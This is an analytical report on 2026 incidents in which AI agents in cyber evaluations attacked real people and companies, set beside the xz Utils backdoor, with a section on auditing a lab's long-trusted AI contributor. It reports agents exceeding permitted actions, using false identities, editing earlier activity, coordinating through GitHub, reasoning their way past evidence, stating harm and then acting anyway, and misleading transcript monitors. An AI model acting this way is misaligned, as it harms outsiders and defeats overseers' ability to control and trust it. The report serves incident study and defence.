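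AISI had given the agent internet access and turned off the developer's cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking. Both were standard in its tests because it wanted to measure the most a model could do. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without this mistake. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and Mythos 5 is not on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

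### How the incident compares with xz

| | xz Utils | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in the project | Co-maintainer after two years of useful work | Stranger with a new account |
| Who had to approve the code | Nobody, by early 2024 | A maintainer, who refused |
| False identities | Probably pressed Collin to share control, and distributions to upgrade | Pressed a maintainer to accept one pull request |
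| Response to awkward questions | A fake fix and a plausible reason for changing the test files | Edited its earlier activity |
| Duration | October 2021 to March 2024 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| First sign | Slow logins | Unusual network traffic |
| Apparent aim | Secret access to other people's computers | Completing the exercise |

The most important difference from the xz case is that the agent had no standing with the maintainer, who read its code before accepting it, as maintainers expect to do with a stranger's code. Jia Tan had stopped being a stranger to the xz project long before adding the backdoor. The incident is therefore evidence that ordinary review can stop an outsider, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would have caught the same agent after two years of good patches. AISI thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases and had depended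 on people being alert.

The agent had no instructions to deceive anyone, but within days it also tried several of the methods that Jia Tan's side had used over years.

### What AISI found in its records

As with xz, a side effect of the attack led to its discovery. The agent had switched to Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff found the pull request, stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live.

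Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt, so the count makes the misbehaviour look more scattered than it was.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. An auditor who read only one of the later runs could have misunderstood where its accounts came from. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

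AISI also began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts (stored records of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task) containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. As of early December 2026, AISI does not appear to have published the result.

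It had also planned an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In October, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR. No findings from that review appear to be public yet.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had started a search of its own five days before AISI's alarm. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had done anything similar. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed:

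- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems.
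- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

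In its first search, Anthropic used AI agents to find runs in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agents missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling records for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The kernel developers' first search for University of Minnesota patches had also been incomplete.

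Anthropic described its second search in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. This time it searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

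| Search | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, the July evaluation | 122 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs |
| AISI, past evaluations | About 40,000 transcripts by August | Not published |
| Anthropic, first search | 141,006 runs | Three incidents |
| Anthropic, second search | About 481 million transcripts | The three incidents and the one from January |

Finding all four incidents again is some evidence that the second search worked, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the second search also knew what these incidents looked like, so an unfamiliar kind of misconduct might have been harder to find.

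METR is to investigate Anthropic's four incidents too. Under their agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published this review either.

### Running the same author again

If investigators of an AI agent still have the model and the transcript, they can come close to returning the agent to an earlier point, changing one circumstance, and seeing whether it acts the same way. Nobody could do this with Jia Tan to see whether the stray full stop of 26 February 2024 would appear again. Collin could read what Jia Tan had committed, but he had no record of what Jia Tan had considered and rejected.

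Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did it for AISI's incident. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, a process called compaction, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The researchers used this to restart the agent at a chosen moment:

1. They stopped the original transcript just before the agent submitted the malicious code, and produced the summary it would have worked from.
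2. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model invented the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and would harm a real person.

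The researchers ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. From about four clarifications onward, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

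Asking the agent about its conduct would have been misleading, because it gave the right answer and then did the opposite. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

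Anthropic used similar methods on the PyPI incident and changed its explanation because of the results. In July it had concluded from the transcripts that the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, and had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

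One test gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the agent had received, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly recognised only about 1% as real, so it could interpret the evidence but did not do so while pursuing its task.

Anthropic's staff then edited the evidence shortly before the agent committed to its plan. With signs of a real system, the agent acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

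The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the rules was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that an agent builds up momentum from its own earlier actions. Commits and release tarballs could not have supported a similar finding about Jia Tan.

Anthropic's July report had presented the internal research model as an encouraging case because it stopped without prompting when it realised its target was real. But when staff replayed it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, which showed that the original outcome had been lucky. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It became much less likely to proceed when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

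In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the agent with the false identities, whose conduct the company called "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's incident involved attempted concealment and contact between agents, neither of which Anthropic had found in its own incidents.

### When a model suspects a test

A replay is a test, and a model that recognises it as one may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues examined this in a broader experiment with 100 invented scenarios, each giving a model a hacking exercise and an opportunity to attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often its written reasoning included a confident statement that the responses to its commands were fake.

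| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that responses were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was usually right that nothing in the exercise was real, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do to real people. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

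The low figures for the newer Claude models may be misleading in the other direction, because these models may have behaved well after working out what the researchers were measuring. They raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Anthropic proposed a more favourable explanation, that changes to its training had reduced the biased reasoning, and found some experimental support for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations still disagreed about this in October. Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates the two explanations.

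The rates also depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulation of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though both had scored 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. A replay is therefore better for testing whether a change in circumstances alters a model's behaviour than for estimating how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work.

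When researchers restart an agent halfway through a task, the transcript already contains its earlier misconduct, which may make the agent more likely to continue misbehaving. Researchers can avoid this by starting from the beginning, but then the agent may never reach the situation they want to study.

### Whether a transcript gives the real reasons

Transcripts of AI agents usually include a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning may not be reliable as a confession or an alibi. Mythos 5 often wrote that its victims were simulated, but its arguments were poor. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It also cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid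 argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training process. Anthropic searched its training records but could not identify a single root cause either.

The model's answers to questions were also unreliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that its operators would not read the reply. When staff asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Staff also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that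 some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, but the tools can produce false descriptions.

False reasoning can also mislead an automated auditor. Anthropic tested new monitors that check stored transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. The monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Reviewers could reduce this risk by first judging an agent's actions without its explanations, much as Collin checked Jia Tan's compiled translations by recreating them.

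Honest explanations may also become scarcer. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Their transcripts still record the commands they run and the files they change, which would be enough to find a malicious pull request. Those records help much less in detecting sabotaged research, which can look like honest work.

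## Applying the xz steps to an AI that contributed for years

The agents in the 2026 incidents attacked strangers, and AISI's agents did so over only a few days. A closer match to xz would be an AI model that had written code, run experiments and drafted conclusions inside a laboratory for years before someone caught it committing sabotage. The laboratory would then have to decide what to do about the model's other work.

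Most writing that links xz to AI is about keeping bad code out. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* repeats a warning that language models can now generate hundreds of legitimate patches like those that earned Jia Tan credibility, in several projects at once. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) uses xz as one of three case studies to argue for building software from modules that people have reviewed and certified. Nobody appears to have published a step-by-step account of how the xz response would work for an AI that was already a trusted contributor, so the comparison below is original reasoning, though sources support the individual facts in it.

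### How much of the laboratories' code AI writes

Jia Tan wrote about 17% of the commits in one compression library. AI now writes most of the new code at some leading developers, though the published figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure below comes from its *When AI builds itself*, and Google's comes from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which also reports a survey by the software company Sonar.

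| Who | AI's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated, subject to engineers' approval |
| Sonar's 1,149 respondents, 2025 | 42% on average | Their own estimates of code that AI generated or significantly assisted |

Google's share of code written by AI had been 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic's was in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share claimed for an individual or team can be much higher than the company's average. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier said that the share was 90% on many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined that statement and estimated about 50% for the whole company. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI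 say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, January 2026) reported that the head of Claude Code had not written any code himself for more than two months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' working time instead of their share of the code. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

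An audit of the AI's past work would need reviewers who already have trouble keeping up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that after they adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions.

### Stopping the model and keeping the evidence

GitHub could cut off Jia Tan by suspending one account, but a laboratory would have to suspend the model itself, because one model can work through any number of accounts at once. All copies of a model have the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so evidence that one copy committed sabotage is evidence against all of them. It is weaker evidence against other versions, which can behave differently. In AISI's replays, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

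OpenAI took a similar step in July 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August it imposed further restrictions on one model, Astra, because of early evidence of its hacking ability. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

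If a laboratory suspended a model for sabotage, researchers would probably move their work to another model in the same way. The switch would not remove the danger if the suspended model had helped build its replacement.

Suspending the model could also disable some of the laboratory's defences. Claude reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before anyone can merge it. OpenAI's researchers use agents to monitor training runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for that work. A laboratory that suspended such a model without notice would need a substitute ready, or would have to stop merging code until it found one.

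When GitHub disabled the xz repository, it blocked people who were trying to study the attack, and a laboratory should avoid doing the same. AISI disabled staff access to its most capable models after its incident, but it kept the transcripts. A laboratory should also keep the model's weights, its instructions and the exact versions of its tools, because replaying the model's work requires all of them.

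### Finding a version to return to

Distributors could restore xz 5.4.5 in a day because it already existed and worked. Anthropic presumably still has its code from before February 2025, nearly all of it written by people, but that code would not run the company's current products. Some software has no human-written version to restore. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, an OpenAI team started with an empty repository and built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Agents generated about a million lines in 1,500 pull requests.

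A baseline for comparison is useful, but an AI that wrote the tests can undermine it too. If the same model wrote a program and its tests, a passing result shows only that the two agree.

The problem is worse if the model's work has influenced how later models learn. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied coding agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own tools and keeping whatever scores well on a set of test problems. When the researchers altered hidden tests so that only code with a backdoor could pass, the best-scoring agent put the backdoor into 12 of 30 new solutions. A milder alteration that did not reward the backdoor never produced an agent that added it unconditionally. An AI that wrote the tests for its successor could reward backdoors in a similar way. The laboratory might then have to return to the last model whose training data, tests and tools did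 not include the suspect's work, if it kept one.

Laboratories could prepare baselines in advance. Enyedi's certified modules would serve this purpose, although they were proposed as a way to prevent attacks. A small set of evaluation and monitoring programs that people had written, reviewed and stored separately would be even more useful after a discovery, because investigators could use them to check everything else.

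### Reading the contributions

Collin's reading method carries over to AI-written code fairly well. For code that Jia Tan had changed repeatedly, the Tukaani notes recommend reading only the final version. This would save a lot of work in a codebase that agents rewrite often. Investigators would also see the parts of a flaw together, even if the author had added them in separate changes. But they would miss code that damaged an experiment and then disappeared in a later rewrite, so they would still need to read the old versions of the code that produced any important result.

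AI reviewers can read far more than Collin could, and they caught most of the memory errors Yang and colleagues had planted. However, the only model able to read a year's work quickly might be the suspect itself, a closely related model, or one the suspect helped train. Such a reviewer might miss the same flaws the suspect would miss, even if it wasn't trying to protect the suspect. Collin had a milder version of this problem when he reviewed commits he had already approved.

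Anthropic's experience suggests a lower detection rate for ordinary mistakes. In a retrospective test, its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public service. These accidental bugs had got past skilled engineers, so they were probably harder than average to find. Claude had not necessarily written them, so the test does not measure how well it would find its own mistakes.

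Investigators could use a model from another company, or one that predates the suspect, to review the changes. Using another company's model would mean showing confidential code to a competitor's system, and an older model would usually be less capable. With either model, investigators could hide known flaws among the changes and count how many it found. This would give them a measured detection rate for their own code, which nobody had for xz, although a sufficiently capable saboteur might still hide flaws better than the testers did.

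Research is harder to audit than code because a misleading conclusion can't be fixed by reverting a line. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an auditor could recalculate the score without trusting the agents. Anthropic also reported that the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, but a dishonest summary could have left that out and still given only correct numbers.

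Stored transcripts partly make up for this. In the LWN discussion of *A backdoor in xz*, helsleym (2024) pointed out that Jia Tan had given much of their help off the mailing list, which made it harder to audit. A laboratory can keep nearly everything its AI reads and does, then replay important decisions under changed conditions. The reasons a model writes down may be false, as the AISI and Anthropic investigations found, but the record of its commands would still show which experiments it ran.

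### Comparing products with their sources

Collin compared each of Jia Tan's tarballs with the repository and recreated the compiled translations. An auditor can do the equivalent for a research report by regenerating every number and graph from the raw results, using analysis code that the suspect did not write. The auditor can then compare the experiments in the report with those in the laboratory's logs.

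This second comparison would expose an experiment that the AI ran but left out of its report, but not one that it chose not to run. For example, the sabotaged study of political bias that Shenoy and colleagues describe never tried the successful source of training examples, so a complete log would have matched the report. To notice the omission, an auditor would have to think through independently how to answer the research question, preferably before reading the AI's plan.

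Trained models are harder to check against their sources than software packages are. Cascadian could rebuild Debian's packages bit for bit, but training a large model twice on the same data rarely gives identical weights, and the second run can cost as much as the first. So a laboratory would probably have to use smaller models to compare training with and without the suspect data.

### Following the work downstream and into other projects

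openSUSE rebuilt every package it had made with the bad xz. A laboratory would similarly have to list the models, datasets and programs that its AI had helped to make, and rebuild the ones that mattered from clean materials. It would also have to trace decisions. If managers released a model partly because an AI-written report found it safe, withdrawing the report would not bring back the model, and people who remembered its conclusion might continue to rely on it. Debian's package tools record what each package depends on. Few organisations keep a comparable record of which findings influenced which decisions.

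Finding an AI's other contributions within the laboratory should be easier than finding Jia Tan's was, because the company can label AI contributions when they arrive and search its own logs by model. The search could still be incomplete, as Anthropic's first one was.

Labels can also be imprecise about who did the work. According to OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The resulting code would be partly the work of those who intervened, as some of Jia Tan's commits were partly Collin's. People can also copy an agent's suggestion into their own work without labelling it. Authorship may become clearer as agents need less help. In October 2026, agents finished 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, compared with 23% in March.

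The search would be much harder outside the company. A commercial model may have contributed to software belonging to millions of customers, many of whom would not have kept transcripts or would not want the developer to read them. The company could warn customers and publish signs to look for, as Freund did, but each customer would have to do their own audit.

### A worked example

Suppose that in one year an AI model contributed 10,000 merged code changes and 200 research reports. These numbers are illustrative, and a large laboratory could easily have more. The OpenAI team's 1,500 pull requests in five months amount to 3,600 a year, so three such teams would produce more than 10,000. In a single analysis of engineering effort, the research group Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each of 7,524 pull requests would have taken a person.

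Collin did not publish the number of commits he read or the hours he spent. This estimate assumes that he read 500 in eight weeks of full-time work, or 12.5 per working day. At that pace, one person would need 800 working days to read 10,000 changes. The estimate also allows ten working days per report, which gives an auditor time to recalculate the results and repeat the main experiment. The table compares reading everything by hand with a plan that takes less human work, in which AI models read everything and people check the riskiest tenth.

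| | People read everything | AI reads everything, people check a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 code changes | 800 person-days | 80 person-days |
| 200 research reports | 2,000 person-days | 200 person-days |
| Total | 2,800 person-days | 280 person-days |
| Staff needed to finish in eight weeks | 70 | 7 |

The estimate for code is optimistic because Collin knew xz better than anyone and many of Jia Tan's commits only changed documentation. The OpenAI team's pull requests averaged about 670 lines. If each pull request took five times as long to read as one of Jia Tan's commits, reading all the code would take 4,000 person-days, and reading a tenth of it would take 400.

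False alarms would add work to the cheaper plan. If the AI readers wrongly flagged 5% of sound code changes, people would have about 500 more to examine, which would take another 40 days at Collin's pace. The false-alarm rate might be much higher for research. At the 35% rate of Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors, the AI readers would wrongly flag about 70 of the 200 reports, and investigating those would take 700 days. A laboratory on a limited budget would do better to choose reports by how much depends on them than by whether an AI reader flagged them.

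To estimate how much might go undetected, suppose that ten of the code changes contain planted flaws and ten of the reports are deliberately misleading. Suppose also that half of the planted flaws are in the riskiest tenth, and that people find half of the flaws the AI readers missed there. AI reviewers caught roughly 80% of the bugs that Yang and colleagues' agents had spread through long commit histories. The rate was about 30% for Anthropic's test on past bugs in its own code and for the best AI auditor of sabotaged research.

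| Work and AI detection rate | Planted flaws | Left after AI reading | Left after human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 80% | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Code, 30% | 10 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Reports, 30% | 10 | 7 | 5.3 |

The human checks remove a quarter of the flaws the AI readers left, but only if people check the right tenth of the work. If the flaws were spread evenly, people would see only a tenth of the remaining ones and find half of those, which would leave 1.9 in code at the higher rate and about 6.7 in the other two cases. A saboteur who knew how the laboratory ranked risk could put every flaw outside the checked tenth.

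The number of flaws found could also mislead the auditors. If the work contained ten bad code changes and ten bad research reports, the AI readers, with detection rates of 80% for code and 30% for research, would find eight of the changes and three of the reports. Someone who looked only at these totals might conclude that the research was more trustworthy than the code.

### Reverting, keeping or redoing

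The laboratory could revert everything the model had contributed, keep whatever passed review, or redo only the work that safety decisions depend on. That work might include tests of whether a model is safe to release and the software that monitors it.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how long engineers would need to replace the code if a laboratory reverted everything. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, a year of Claude's code at the 2026 rate would take the same engineers 6.4 years to write at their 2024 rate. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity, so rewriting only the useful code would take less time. Another AI could rewrite it faster, but the laboratory would then need a reason to trust that AI.

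The third approach would take 400 person-days, or eight weeks for ten people, if 10 of the reports and 200 of the code changes support safety decisions. This assumes 20 person-days to redo each report and one to rewrite each change.

| Approach | Cost in the example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revert everything | Possibly years of replacement work | People may already have acted on false conclusions or released models trained on bad data |
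| Keep what passes | 280 person-days, plus false alarms | Several planted flaws probably remain, most of them in research if the code readers do well |
| Redo safety work | 400 person-days | Flaws remain in everything else, and someone may have left important work off the list |

Redoing the safety work takes more effort than the checks in the second approach, but it does not depend on anyone recognising a flaw. Suppose three of the ten misleading reports supported safety decisions. Readers with a 30% detection rate would probably catch one of them. A new team would replace all three if it started from the original question and did not reuse the AI's code, data or choice of experiments. The new team could make its own mistakes, but these would be unlikely to match what the saboteur wanted.

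An audit can also combine these approaches. Safety work is worth redoing even without evidence against a particular report, because an undetected error could lead to the release of a dangerous model. For ordinary code, AI review with some human checks is more proportionate. Reverting makes sense where a working older version exists, as it did for xz, and for any part that gives outsiders access or turns off a safeguard. People would have to decide what belongs in each group, since a list drafted by the suspected AI could omit the work that needed redoing.

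### Whether xz is a good model

The best argument for using xz as a model is that in both situations a contributor gained authority through useful work and then abused it. Most of the work was probably sound, other people had built on it, and nobody could rely on the contributor's explanations. These facts make a freeze, a baseline, a review and a downstream search necessary, whether the contributor is a person or an AI. The xz response is also unusually well documented, and the people involved had to make their decisions before they knew how the case would turn out, whereas the organisers of an experiment know the answer from the start.

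The similarity between the two cases helps a laboratory decide which questions to ask, but it is much less useful for judging whether the methods used on xz will work again. Collin's systematic review found no further sabotage, but nobody knows whether there was any to find, so the case is little evidence that reading every contribution is an effective defence, even for a project the size of xz.

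The xz steps may not work as well on a larger project, because one person could understand nearly all of xz and remember why most changes were there. Many packages depend on xz despite its small size, and Enyedi cites research that found nearly 30,000 of them in Debian and Ubuntu. The kernel's re-review of the University of Minnesota patches shows that a larger project can divide the reading among specialists. However, those specialists knew their parts of the code because people had written and maintained them. If AI has written most of a laboratory's code for several years, there may be no human specialist to ask.

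The type of harm is a more serious difference. Once Freund had shown what the backdoor did, nobody could reasonably call it an honest mistake. People can argue indefinitely about whether a weak choice of experiment was an honest mistake, so a laboratory might never get the clear verdict that justified withdrawing xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Redoing the most important research avoids the need for a verdict, but only for the part that the laboratory has the resources to repeat.

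The way the xz backdoor was discovered may also make the case unrepresentative. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) said that "we got really, really lucky" and argued that similar operations had probably succeeded before. If so, xz was an attack with a noticeable mistake, and more careful attacks might require a different response. Luck affected when people found the backdoor, but it also helped them clean up, because Freund's discovery gave everyone a sample of the malicious code, the two affected releases and the accounts involved. A laboratory might have only a worrying replay or a pattern of odd results, and so not know where to start.

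An AI might also do harm without a plan like Jia Tan's. For example, its training could have given it a tendency to favour results that please whoever grades the work, which would slant many reports slightly. The xz response is poorly suited to finding this, because it was a search for a few hidden acts, but random sampling could work well. Suppose a fifth of the 200 reports were slanted and auditors examined 20 at random, recognising a slanted one 30% of the time. They would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 200 reports were bad, their chance would be 3%. A laboratory would therefore need a random sample to look for a widespread tendency, as well as a targeted search for deliberate sabotage.
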